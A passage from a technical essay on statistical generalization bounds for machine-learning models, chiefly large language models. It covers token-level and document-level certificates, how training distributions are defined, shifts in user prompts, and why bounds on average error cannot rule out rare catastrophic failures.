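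The finite-class bound with M = 1,000 does not fix this, because the vote was not one of the 1,000 classifiers submitted. It could have been any of 2^1,000 combinations, depending on which classifiers the developer had to reverse. Setting M = 2^1,000 gives a margin of about 19 points and a limit of 59 percent, which is correct but vacuous.

Recht and colleagues found little sign of such damage on the two benchmarks. Each point of accuracy gained on the old test images went with a gain of about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 points on the new ImageNet images. If newer networks had owed their progress to tuning on the old images, their advantage should have shrunk on the new ones. Overfitting may have been limited because developers take notice of a test score mainly when it beats the previous best, which limits how much they learn from the test set. The networks people test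 may also be too similar to each other for much overfitting to occur.

Like the earlier evidence on reused test sets, this supports the networks' ranking more than their certificates, since tuning could have lowered every network's error on the old images by about the same amount. Recht and colleagues say that ruling this out would probably take a new test set from exactly the original distribution, such as images that each benchmark's creators had set aside at random and kept hidden. They knew of no such images for either benchmark.

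## Bounds for large language models and the quantity they limit

The tokens in a language model's training text are not i.i.d., because each one depends on those before it. Researchers have dealt with this either by treating whole documents as the examples or by applying the martingale method to individual tokens. The token-level bounds are much lower, but they limit a different quantity from the document-level bounds.

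### Documents as examples

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its usual loss is the *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. In bits, the loss is 1 when that probability is one half and 10 when it is 1/1,024. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Guessing uniformly among them gives a loss of 15.62 bits per token, so a bound at or above that value is vacuous.

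Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, computed the first informative bounds for such models. They treated the documents in OpenWebText, a 9-billion-token collection of web pages, as i.i.d. draws, and defined the loss on a document as its average log loss per token. This allows the tokens within a document to depend on each other in any way.

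Hoeffding's inequality needs a loss with a limited range, but the log loss is infinite if the model gives zero probability to a token that occurs. Lotfi and colleagues solved this with *prediction smoothing*, which mixes the model's probabilities with a uniform guess over the V tokens in the vocabulary:

p(token) = (1 − α) · p_model(token) + α/V

The bound applies to the smoothed model. For α = 0.1 and V = 50,000, that model's loss on any token is at most log₂(V/α), or about 18.9 bits, and smoothing adds at most 0.15 bits to it. A larger α narrows the range of the loss but makes the predictions worse. The best value was found by search and counted as part of the model's description.

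The rest is the same as in the description-length bound, except that the margin is multiplied by the range of the loss. Since n is now the number of documents, the description has to be extremely short. They started from the random-subspace method that had given short descriptions of image classifiers and added *low-rank adaptation*, which writes the change to a large weight matrix as the product of two much thinner ones. They trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from scratch in this restricted form.

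The bound on the compressed model's loss was 12.12 bits per token, only about 1.6 bits above its validation loss of 10.53. The bound on its top-1 error, the share of tokens for which the model's most likely prediction is wrong, was 96.41 percent, compared with 99.99 percent for guessing. These bounds were high mainly because the model itself was poor, and it often wrote ungrammatical text. The same architecture trained in the ordinary way had a validation loss of 4.35 bits per token, but its bound was 70.76.

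Lotfi and colleagues also report that larger models get better bounds, and they say this disproves the claim that large models merely get better at repeating their training data. But the differences are small. The bounds for five models with 124 million to 849 million parameters lie between 11.95 and 12.12 bits, and the top-1 bounds show no consistent trend. Their experiment with word order is more convincing. When they shuffled the tokens within each training sequence, the bounds became worse and the top-1 bound became vacuous, so the certificates depend on structure in the text.

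### Azuma's inequality and tokens as examples

A data set contains far more tokens than documents. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues used this to certify deployed models.

Take a fixed model h whose smoothed loss always lies in an interval of length Δ, and a text of m tokens. Let Zᵢ be the expected loss on token i, given all the tokens before it, minus the loss that actually occurred. Given the earlier tokens, Zᵢ has an average of zero and lies in an interval of length Δ, so the martingale version of Hoeffding's proof limits the average of exp(λ(Z₁ + … + Zₘ)) to exp(mλ²Δ²/8). Markov's inequality with λ = 4t/Δ² then gives

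P[ (Z₁ + … + Zₘ)/m ≥ t ] ≤ exp(−2mt²/Δ²)

This is *Azuma's inequality*, which the mathematician Kazuoki Azuma published in 1967. The weighted union bound over descriptions extends it to models chosen after seeing the text. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model with a k-bit description satisfies

(1/m) Σ E[lossᵢ | earlier tokens] ≤ (1/m) Σ lossᵢ + Δ √( (k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2m) )

The right side looks like the document-level bound, except that m counts tokens. For the Amber data set, a mixture of web pages, code, scientific papers and other text, m is 1.2 trillion. A model with 7 billion weights of 2 bits each has a description of 14 billion bits, or about 0.012 bits per token, which gives a margin of about 6 percentage points on the top-1 error. This requires no special training, only *quantizing* the finished model, which means rounding its weights to a few bits each.

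Lotfi and colleagues applied the bound to quantized versions of LLaMA2, a family of models Meta released in 2023. These are their results for 2-bit weights, from the full list in their appendix.

| Model | Bound on log loss (bits per token) | Bound on top-1 error (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 4.28 | 47.55 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-7B | 4.54 | 49.10 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 4.52 | 47.85 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-13B | 4.77 | 49.82 |
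| LLaMA2-70B | 6.14 | 56.24 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-70B | 6.40 | 58.26 |
| Random guessing | 14.97 | 99.99 |

(The main text gives 6.39 bits and 58.26 percent for LLaMA2-70B. These figures almost exactly match the appendix's entry for the chat version, so they probably belong to that model.)

The largest model has the worst bound even though larger models fit the text better. At 2 bits per weight, the margin on the top-1 error is about 20 points for 70 billion weights, which outweighs the better fit. The chat versions, which Meta trained further for dialogue, have looser bounds than the originals. Lotfi and colleagues conclude that this training made the models worse at predicting the next token of ordinary text. This is little evidence of how good they are as assistants, since the loss doesn't measure that.

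GPT-2 with 124 million parameters gets a bound of 7.61 bits on OpenWebText after quantization alone, and it produces coherent sentences. In contrast, a sample from the model with the best document-level bound is incoherent and begins "th he the startedt at its".

### Redrawn tokens after contexts already seen

The token-level bound limits the average of the model's expected losses at each position in the data set, not its expected loss on a new document. To compute this average, one would keep the text before each position as it is in the data and find the model's expected loss when the next token is redrawn from the process that generated the text. Lotfi and colleagues say that the bound ensures generalization when next tokens are redrawn after contexts in the data, but not when the contexts are different.

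How hard this is for a model depends on the context. After "The capital of France is", a redrawn token will almost always match the original, so a model that has memorized the sentence would do well. After "She opened the door and saw", hundreds of continuations are plausible, so remembering the original token helps little.

The token-level bound can use the larger sample size because it limits a different quantity. A guarantee for new documents from the same source would require showing that the documents in the data set are representative. For a model chosen after seeing those documents, this takes a union bound in which n is the number of documents. If Amber's documents averaged 1,000 tokens, there would be 1.2 billion of them, and the margin on the top-1 error of the 2-bit LLaMA2-7B would be about 200 percentage points, compared with 6 for the token-level bound.

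Lotfi and colleagues give several reasons to think that the token-level quantity is still informative. They used LLaMA2-7B as a stand-in for the process that generates text, and measured how uncertain the next token is after contexts from Amber. The uncertainty fell after the start of a text but stayed high on average, so redrawn tokens will often differ from the originals. A model therefore can't achieve a low value just by repeating its training text.

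They also estimated the quantity for four versions of GPT-2, again drawing the new tokens from LLaMA2-7B. Its correlation with the models' average accuracy on other language tasks was 97.9 percent. This is weak evidence, because almost any two measures of quality would correlate highly across four models of one family that all improve with size. The correlation is also with the quantity rather than the bound. For the quantized GPT-2 models, the bound rises from 7.61 bits at 124 million parameters to 10.47 at 774 million, while performance on the other tasks improves.

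Another comparison tests whether the bound reflects more than simple word statistics. A *Markov chain* predicts the next token from counts of what followed the last few tokens. The best bound for such a model was 10.5 bits, with one token of context, and longer contexts made it worse because the table of counts grew too large. GPT-2's bound was much better, at 7.6 bits with 1,024 tokens of context. However, a version of GPT-2 that could see only the last four tokens had a bound of 7.9 bits, so four tokens of context are enough for nearly all of the certified improvement over guessing.

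In some applications, known contexts are the ones that matter. Biologists who design antibodies often start from an existing amino acid sequence and use a model to suggest changes, and the training contexts can serve as these starting sequences. For a model with 94 million parameters trained on antibody sequences, the bound was 1.62 bits per token, compared with 4.86 for guessing. A new question to a chatbot, however, is probably a context that is not in any data set.

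### A bound that uses the variation of the loss

The bound from Azuma's inequality depends on the full range of the loss at every token, although the loss rarely comes near its maximum. David Freedman published an inequality in 1975 that mostly replaces this range with the variance of the loss, given the earlier tokens. But nobody knows that variance for natural text. In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) derived a version that can be computed entirely from the data and the model.

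Their substitute for the unknown average is the loss the model itself expects. Let Yᵢ be the average loss on token i if the token came from the model's own probabilities, and let Aᵢ be Yᵢ minus the actual loss. Choose a number t > 0 small enough that tAᵢ is always above −1, and let v(a) = a − ln(1 + a). With Zᵢ as before,

exp( tZᵢ − v(tAᵢ) ) = exp( t(Zᵢ − Aᵢ) ) · (1 + tAᵢ)

The difference Zᵢ − Aᵢ is the true expected loss minus Yᵢ, which doesn't depend on the next token. Call t times this difference μ. The average of tAᵢ is −μ, so the whole expression has an average of e^μ(1 − μ), which is never more than 1. Multiplying over all tokens and applying Markov's inequality shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

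(1/m) Σ Zᵢ ≤ ln(1/δ)/(mt) + (1/m) Σ v(tAᵢ)/t

For small a, v(a) is about a²/2, so the last term is roughly t/2 times the mean squared difference between the actual loss and the loss expected under the model's predictions. Anyone with the model and the text can compute this term. Because t must not depend on the data, Finzi and colleagues fixed 1,000 candidate values in advance and used a union bound to account for choosing among them.

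Let C be the description length in nats plus ln(1,000/δ), all divided by the number of tokens. (One nat is about 1.44 bits.) The bound on the token-level risk is then the training loss plus four terms:

- C ln V, which comes from the largest possible loss
- Σ√C, where Σ measures how much the loss varies around what the model expected
- √(2C), the cost of smoothing
- the increase in training loss caused by quantization

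The bound here multiplies the largest possible loss by C, whereas Azuma's inequality multiplies the range of the loss by √C. This is a large improvement when C is small.

The worked example has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, 3 bits per weight and 20 training tokens per parameter. This ratio of tokens to parameters is roughly *compute-optimal*, meaning that it gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training computation. C is then 3 ln 2/20, rounded to 1/9, and ln V is about 11. The four terms are about 1.2, 0.03, 0.47 and 0.1, so the bound is about 1.8 nats above the training loss. For a typical training loss of 2 nats, the bound is 3.8 nats per token, well below the 11 at which it would be vacuous. Using Azuma's inequality would add about 3 nats to the training loss instead of 1.8.

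A loss of 2 nats means the model gives the actual next token a geometric mean probability of about 1 in 7, compared with about 1 in 45 at 3.8 nats. The certificate therefore proves the model has learned a great deal about the text, but it would also hold for a much worse model.

Finzi and colleagues evaluated the bound on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Pythia's developers published its training data and copies of the models saved during training, so Finzi's team could pick copies trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. They rounded the weights to 4 bits and estimated the losses from a sample of 10,000 tokens with their contexts. They left out the largest model because it did not quantize properly.

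The bound and the training loss both fell as the models grew. The terms for loss variation and quantization also fell, but together they contributed only a fraction of a nat. The two largest terms, C ln V and the smoothing term, stayed the same because the number of bits per training token was fixed. Most of the improvement in the bound therefore came from a better fit to the training text rather than from a smaller certified gap.

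They argued that the gap itself should shrink, using the area between a model's loss curve and its final loss to estimate how much information the model absorbs in training. For Pythia, this estimate grew only about as fast as the square root of the number of parameters, so the information per training token fell with scale. However, the estimate does not provide an actual description of the model, and at Pythia's sizes it gave worse bounds than quantization.

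Finzi and colleagues acknowledge several limitations. They think the smoothing term is too pessimistic. They give evidence that models contain little information per token, but do not explain why. Their bounds limit only the token-level gap. They find it intuitive that good prediction after the training contexts should carry over to full sequences, but leave this step open. They also suggest that the log loss on natural text may matter less than the quality of what a model writes.

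### Bounds from 2026

Finding shorter descriptions of a model is the most direct way to lower these bounds. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model by how it was trained instead of by its weights. A "student" model generates random batches of text, using random numbers that anyone can reproduce. A "teacher" model trained on real text picks one batch, following a rule that makes the picks resemble the teacher's own output. The student trains on that batch, and the process repeats. The list of picks is all that is needed to rebuild the student. Each pick takes about as many bits as the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over batches, which is small when the distributions are similar. The length of the description doesn't depend directly on the number of parameters.

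The descriptions of compute-optimal models took about one bit per parameter, which would reduce the gap in the worked case above from 1.8 to about 0.7 nats. On OpenWebText split into single characters, the certified gap for a model with 247 million parameters was 0.26 nats per character, while random guessing gives a loss of about 4.6 nats. The bounds became tighter as the models grew, up to about a billion parameters.

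These certificates cover the student, not the teacher that learned from real text. Finding the picks would also take impractically long, so Qiu and colleagues calculate the description's length without producing the description. This is valid because the bound only requires that a short description exists. The bound is the 2025 theorem with a smaller C, and it still limits the loss on tokens redrawn after contexts in the data.

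Other work from 2026 does address new sequences, but it makes assumptions about how text arises. The mixing bound by Kavian and colleagues limits the average gap on new sequences, but it depends on the shared information and the mixing speed, neither of which can be determined from a single data set. In their experiments with short children's stories, longer contexts improved predictions on new text, but improved the fit to the training text even more.

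In *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model*, Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber (2026) assume that all documents follow the same rules and that each has its own hidden context. They derive how fast a Transformer's error on new documents falls as the number and length of the training documents grow. This rate does not certify any particular model. They also say that their model of text is not meant to generate text. For example, it cannot make most tokens extremely unlikely, as they are in real sentences.

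Another approach fixes the model first and then tests it on sampled sequences. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, did this for the smallest GPT-2 and Gemma-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The penalty in their bound depends on how many features the test data activate, and the bound becomes non-vacuous with about 50,000 sequences. They drew these sequences at random from a fixed data set, so the certificate applies to that data set, not to text in general.

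Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal concede that applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the frozen model's loss would give a tighter bound, but they prefer theirs because it links generalization to the model's internal structure. The numerical difference is large. With 50,000 independent documents not used in training, and the smoothing in the GPT-2 example above, the held-out test bound adds only about 0.1 bits per token to the observed loss. It also covers new documents from the same source.

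None of these results certifies a leading model of 2026. The largest language model they cover is LLaMA2-70B, from 2023. The token-level bounds depend on the number of bits per training token, so size alone does not rule out a larger model. With 200 tokens per parameter instead of 20, the worked case gives a gap of about 0.4 nats. But outsiders rarely know how many parameters a commercial model has, and they cannot quantize its weights without access to them. A held-out test, by contrast, requires only the probabilities that the model gives to fresh documents.

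## Whether a language model has a well-defined training distribution

Every certificate bounds an average over some distribution. For the cat photographs, that distribution could come from drawing pictures at random from an archive, but the text of the internet did not come from random draws. A language model's distribution could be defined in several ways, and the same certified number would mean something different under each.

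### Candidate distributions

The most concrete candidate is the corpus. Someone could pick positions in it at random and test how well a model predicts the next token at each one. The draws are independent because a computer makes them, and the certificate covers the average loss over the whole corpus. Lotfi and colleagues considered training a model on such random positions and bounding its loss on the others, but rejected the idea because models normally train on continuous text and because the certificate would cover only text already collected. With enough computing time, one could measure the loss on all of that text directly.

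The training distribution could also be defined by a hypothetical process that produced the corpus and could produce more. Lotfi and colleagues describe one that draws whole documents independently and joins them with end-of-text markers. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) also assumes independent documents from a fixed language distribution. A document-level certificate would then cover new documents, which is closer to what users need. But nobody can run the process again to check that its draws were independent, or to find out which new documents count as its output.

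The token-level bounds only require each next token to have a probability given the text before it. The contexts don't have to be a random sample, because Azuma's inequality holds for any process that produces tokens in order. But these probabilities are also hypothetical. A long context has usually occurred only once, so the certificate depends on what else its author might have written next.

The distribution could also be the stream of prompts that users send to a deployed model. The developer's logs record these prompts, and this distribution matters most to users. But prompts come without correct answers, so the developer must also define a loss for the model's responses.

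### How developers assemble the training data

In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) document every step of building the training data for a family of open models with up to 32 billion parameters. They started with 252.6 billion web documents. Rules about spam, length, repetition and language removed 85 percent of these, and deduplication cut the remaining 38.8 billion to 9.7 billion. They sorted the rest into 24 topics and 20 levels of quality. They then trained many small models on different mixtures and used the results to predict which mixture would do best on a set of test tasks. The chosen mixture contains far more science and software than the web does. They also repeated the best documents and dropped the worst. In one example, the top 5 percent appear seven times and the bottom 40 percent not at all.

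*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes six open models trained on much more synthetic text, meaning text generated by language models or other programs. Four of the models trained on 22 trillion tokens, about 10 trillion of them synthetic. The team wanted to "expand the model's support beyond natural data", for instance with explicit reasoning, which is scarce in ordinary text. Training of the largest model began before the data were ready, so the team changed the mixture partway through to bring the total into line with the other models.

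Other recent reports describe similar steps. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) reports 20.7 trillion training tokens after several filters and the removal of near-duplicates. *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes lengthening the training texts in three stages and changing the mixture each time. The share of text about tool use and multi-step tasks rose from 1.5 to 3.3 percent.

The table shows what each step does to a sample that starts out as independent draws from one distribution.

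| Step | Independence | Distribution that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering each document by a fixed rule | Holds | The original, restricted to documents that pass |
| Deduplication | Fails, because whether a document stays depends on the others | One that changes with the size of the crawl |
| Repeating the best documents | Fails, because the copies are identical | A reweighted version of the original |
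| Choosing a mixture of sources | Holds | The developer's mixture |
| Adding synthetic text | Holds if each text has its own random prompt | Includes the output of the generating program |
| Changing the mixture between stages | Holds | A different one in each stage |
| Reinforcement learning on the model's own outputs | Fails, because earlier outputs change the model that writes later ones | None that stays fixed |

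Deduplication makes a document's share of the corpus depend on how many pages the developer collected. Suppose that 1 percent of web pages are copies of the same licence notice. A crawl of a million pages contains about 10,000 copies, and a crawl of a billion contains about 10 million, but deduplication leaves one in each case. No fixed distribution over documents therefore describes both deduplicated crawls.

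Synthetic text has the best-defined distribution of any part of the corpus. A known program generated it using random numbers, and the developer can run that program again. A certificate for this part would cover the program's future output but not text written by people.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The next attempts come from the changed model. In K2-Horizon's training for long tasks, updates arrived while attempts were still under way, so several versions of the model could write parts of the same attempt. The team discarded groups of attempts that all received the same score, so which tasks influenced training also depended on what the model could already do.

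The martingale method still works for data like these, but it would bound the final model's expected loss on attempts by earlier versions of the model. Testing the model after training, when it no longer changes, is more useful. A developer can draw new tasks at random and run the model on them, and the resulting attempts do have a fixed distribution, which depends on the collection of tasks and the simulated environment.

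Later training also changes which distribution the model's probabilities should match. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*, illustrate this with a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time. A model that imitates written reports of coin tosses should give heads its share in those reports, which may be more than 60 percent if people tend to write about heads. A model that estimates the coin's odds should answer 60 percent, and one that has to guess the next toss should always answer heads. This change may help explain why the chat versions of LLaMA2, whose extra training aimed at good answers rather than typical continuations, had looser bounds on ordinary text.

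### Whether text is stationary and ergodic

Some bounds for dependent data make further assumptions about the process that generates the text, such as stationarity and ergodicity. A process is *stationary* if the probability of a given string is the same at every position. A stationary process is *ergodic* if the frequency of each string in a single endless text converges to that probability.

Tossing the same coin forever is ergodic, but the process is no longer ergodic if the coin's bias is first picked uniformly at random between 0 and 1. Before the bias is known, each toss has an even chance of landing heads, yet the share of heads settles at the chosen bias, which is probably not one half. The *ergodic decomposition* theorem shows that every stationary process is a mixture of ergodic processes, one of which is chosen at random at the start.

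Dębowski (2017) argues in *Is Natural Language a Perigraphic Process?* that natural language is probably not ergodic, because texts have topics. The word "bijection" is more frequent in a book on mathematics than in one on palaeontology, and if the topic persists, reading further in either book never reveals how common the word is in the whole library. Mixing processes are ergodic, so a bound that relies on mixing within a text assumes that the topic does not persist indefinitely. Drawing many books at random avoids the problem, which is a good reason to treat documents as the examples.

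The same difficulty applies to the corpus as a whole, because its documents all come from one world with one history. Like the photographs drawn from one of two archives, these documents can support predictions about others from the same history, but not about the average over all the histories that might have happened. Dębowski notes that a single sequence of data, even an infinite one, cannot show whether a process is ergodic.

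Stationarity is even less plausible. The next token is harder to predict at the start of a text than later on, and new names and events keep appearing in text. The main bounds for language models do not need either property. Hoeffding's inequality requires the documents to be independent of each other, but tokens within a document can depend on each other in any way. Azuma's inequality allows the probabilities to change at every token.

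### A certificate without a known training set

A generalization bound can certify a model whose training distribution is unknown. Lotfi and colleagues computed bounds for LLaMA2 on the Amber data set without knowing what data Meta had trained the models on. They could not tell whether that data included Amber, but they point out that the bounds are valid either way.

The bound holds whether or not Meta trained on Amber, because the union bound covers every model with a short description, however someone found it. If Meta did train on Amber, the penalty for description length allows for any fit to that sample. If Meta did not, the penalty is unnecessary, and without it the margin on the 7-billion-parameter model's top-1 error would fall from about 6 percentage points to almost nothing.

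In both cases, the certificate covers redrawn tokens in Amber, not Meta's own corpus. So the complications of modern training matter mainly when someone uses the training data as the sample. With any other sample, the certificate applies to the distribution the sample came from, and the practical problem is to find a sample that represents how people will use the model.

### How prompts change after release

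*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) compares groups of English prompts from WildChat, a collection of a million requests that people sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024. It uses MAUVE, a similarity score that is close to 1 for similar collections of text and close to 0 for very different ones. Random splits scored 0.96 on average. Prompts from different periods scored 0.54, prompts from different types of user (grouped by when they started and how often they wrote) scored 0.61, and prompts from different places scored 0.05.

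To test whether the differences matter, they trained models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on prompts and responses from one group. They then compared each with a model trained on data that matched the test prompts, using GPT-4o to judge the answers.

| Difference between training and test prompts | Comparisons lost to the matched model (percent) | Comparisons won (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 44 | 37 |
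| Type of user | 87 | 2 |
| Place | 88 | 1 |

The abstract summarizes these results as a 73 percent average loss, which is the share of comparisons lost, not a 73 percent fall in quality. The effect of time alone was modest, though it grew with the gap between training and testing. This comparison was also mild, because the matched model's data included the earlier months as well as the latest.

The similarity scores do not predict the damage well. Prompts from different types of user were more alike than prompts from different periods, yet the models did far worse when the type of user changed than when the period did. One possible reason is that frequent users often resend the same template, so a matched model may have trained on near-copies of the test prompts. The differences between places may partly reflect language, since one example prompt from Paris is in French despite the restriction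 to English. The study gives good evidence that prompts change, but its estimate of how much this harms a widely used model is less certain.

### Certifying a sample of real traffic

A developer could use logged prompts to certify a model that did not train on them. Suppose the developer keeps all the prompts from one week, draws 10,000 at random, and has people grade the model's responses. If 300 are bad, the certified limit on the rate of bad responses to that week's prompts is about 3.3 percent, as for the cat classifier. This guarantee is strong because the developer's random draws make the sample independent, even if thousands of users copied their prompts from each other.

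But the guarantee covers only a week that has already ended. If 5 percent of the next week's prompts come from a new app and resemble nothing in the logs, the model could fail on all of them, raising its overall error rate to about 8 percent. We can't tell from the sample how soon this might happen. WildChat's prompts changed considerably within about a year, but another service's traffic could change faster or more slowly.

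The traffic also depends on the model. In a conversation, users write each message after the first in response to what the model has just written, so logs from an old model are not a random sample of conversations with its replacement. A better model may also attract different users or encourage people to try harder tasks.

Repeating the test every week would reveal gradual changes, but only after users had encountered the new errors. At 95 percent confidence, an average of two or three of the 52 certificates each year could also be false. The certificates would still be useful for monitoring a service whose errors are easy to correct. To extend a certificate to the following week, the developer has to assume something about how much the traffic can change.

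### What "out of distribution" means for a language model

An input is *out of distribution* when it does not come from the distribution that a model was trained or tested on. This definition is hard to apply to models trained on much of the internet. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) describes the boundary between in and out of distribution as blurry for such models, and *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) describes truly out-of-distribution data sets as hard to define. The second paper therefore begins with a small artificial case, a model trained only on children's stories written by GPT-4. These stories contain essentially no spelling mistakes, so a misspelled word is clearly out of distribution.

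Simple definitions of "in distribution" do not work well for larger models. *LMD3* (Kirchenbauer, Honke and colleagues, 2024) counts a text as in distribution if it comes directly from the training corpus and as out of distribution otherwise. This definition is precise, but it excludes nearly every new question from a user, even those very similar to the training text. A definition that includes every text with positive probability would exclude almost nothing.

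Kirchenbauer and colleagues also measured the density of the training data around a question, meaning how much similar text the data contains. They fine-tuned a model on exam questions plus paraphrases of 1,000 test questions. Measured density rose for those test questions and predicted the improvement in the model's answers. The results for a full pretraining corpus were less clear. Texts with many close neighbours were slightly easier for the model to predict, but the correlation reversed when they estimated density from a random part of the corpus. Distance from the training data is therefore a matter of degree and depends on how it is measured.

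That distance can still matter a lot. According to the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), language models cope fairly well with mild changes, but their performance can fall abruptly when the text switches to another language or to very specialized jargon. Some inputs are also unavoidably new. The web pages in Olmo 3's corpus end in December 2024, so they contain no reports of later events.

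For a certificate, "in distribution" has an exact meaning, but it describes sources of text rather than individual prompts, because two sources can produce the same prompt at different rates. Suppose a model makes errors on 1 percent of English prompts and 20 percent of prompts in a rare language. Its error rate is about 1.2 percent if 99 percent of the prompts are in English and the rest are in the rare language, but 10.5 percent if the prompts are split evenly. Even if the model trained on plenty of text in both languages, a certificate for the first mixture does not apply to the second.

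## Why a bound on average error cannot rule out rare catastrophic errors

Even if the mix of users' prompts never changes, so that a certificate from last week's traffic also holds for next week's, it limits only the average error. If a service handles 1.2 billion requests a week, a certified error rate of 4.2 percent allows about 50 million errors, and a misspelled name counts the same as an AI agent deleting a company's only copy of its records. Testers could instead assign a loss of 1 to catastrophes and 0 to everything else. But if catastrophes are rare, the tests will probably contain none, and their absence would not rule them out.

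### The rule of three

If a system fails on each request with probability p, independently of other requests, the probability of no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−pn). This is below 5 percent whenever pn exceeds ln 20, or about 3. So if n tests produce no failures, then with 95 percent confidence

p ≤ 3/n

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. It is the exact binomial limit for zero errors, which was 0.03 percent for 10,000 photographs. For a million tests, it is three failures per million requests. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026). If each of them made one request a week, a million tests without a failure would be consistent with anywhere from zero to about 3,600 failures a week.

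No formula that uses only the test results can improve on the 3/n limit at 95 percent confidence. A system with a failure rate just under 3/n has a slightly more than 5 percent chance of passing all n tests, so a method that reported a limit below 3/n after a clean test would be wrong more than 5 percent of the time for some such systems. The more general bounds are looser. After the same million clean tests, Hoeffding's inequality allows about 1.5 million failures a week, and even the lowest possible PAC-Bayes certificate allows about 12,700.

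Lowering the limit to one failure a week would take 3.6 billion tests without a failure, as many as the requests the service handles in three weeks. Limiting the chance of any failure in a given week to 5 percent would take about 70 billion such tests.

Developers may have other reasons to trust a system, and Bayesian statistics can include these as a probability distribution over p, chosen before testing. The predicted chance of a failure can then depend almost entirely on which distribution they choose. If every failure rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, then after n clean tests the next m requests are all free of failures with probability (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After a million clean tests, the chance of a week with no failures is only 0.08 percent. Suppose instead that the starting distribution gives a 50 percent chance that the system cannot fail, and spreads the other 50 percent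 evenly over failure rates from 0 to 1. After the same tests, the chance of any failure that week is about one in a million.

### When the loss reflects severity

So far, the loss has counted catastrophes without weighing them against ordinary errors. Suppose that a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a catastrophe a loss of B. Hoeffding's inequality then multiplies the margin by the range of the loss:

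R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + B · √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

If a catastrophe is as bad as a million wrong answers, the bound's margin after a million tests is about 1,200. This makes the bound useless, because a model that answered every request wrongly but never caused a catastrophe would have an average loss of 1. If no catastrophe occurs in n tests, the rule of three limits the contribution of catastrophes to the average loss to 3B/n, where B is the loss from one catastrophe. Here that limit is 3, which is still three times the average loss of the model that is always wrong. Reducing it to 0.01 would take 300 million tests without a catastrophe, or ten times as many if a catastrophe were ten times as bad.

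Using the observed variance of the loss in a bound doesn't rule out rare catastrophic errors. A sample with no catastrophes has the same low variance whether their probability is zero or one in a million. Bounds that use this variance therefore include a term proportional to the largest possible loss, as the 2025 bound for language models by Finzi and colleagues does.

If the loss has no upper limit, no bound on its average is possible without further assumptions. An event with probability 1/(100n) is missing from about 99 percent of samples of size n, and its loss could be large enough to make the true average arbitrarily large. Lotfi and colleagues avoided this problem for the log loss by smoothing the model's predictions, but smoothing does not limit how much harm a model can do.

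### Flight software and driverless cars

Engineers encountered this problem with software for aircraft and other systems whose failure can kill people. In 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical methods would require impractical amounts of testing. For a target of one failure per billion hours, the rule of three requires three billion hours of testing without a failure. That is about 340,000 years on one computer, or 34 years on 10,000 computers.

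Butler and Finelli also examined two shortcuts. Reliability growth models predict future failures from how quickly failures become rarer as programmers fix faults, but they still require excessive testing. The other shortcut is to run several versions of a program written by separate teams. If two versions each failed once in 100,000 hours, independently of each other, both would fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. However, nobody has proved that separately written versions fail independently. Different teams may make the same mistake on the same difficult input, and directly measuring how often versions fail together would require the testing that the shortcut was meant to avoid.

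Littlewood and Strigini (1993) observed in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that the reliability that society requires of critical software is often near or beyond the limit of what engineers can demonstrate. Such software may still be reliable enough. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most critical class of software, but accepts that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

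*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, makes similar calculations for driverless cars. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, the RAND report's benchmark was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the rate for human drivers in the United States. By the rule of three, showing that driverless cars are no worse takes 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

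Proving that the cars are safer than people is much harder. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites RAND's estimate that showing a 20 percent improvement would take 5 billion miles of driving. Over that distance, about 55 deaths would be expected at the human rate and 44 at the improved rate, so testers would have to observe dozens of deaths to tell the two apart. The 2020 paper criticizes RAND for using a Gaussian approximation, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes but changes the result little when the expected number is 44. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone cannot show that the cars are safe enough before they go on sale.

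Testing a chatbot costs much less per test than driving a car costs per mile, but the number of requests users send to a chatbot is far larger than the number of miles a test fleet drives.

### Backdoors that testing does not reveal

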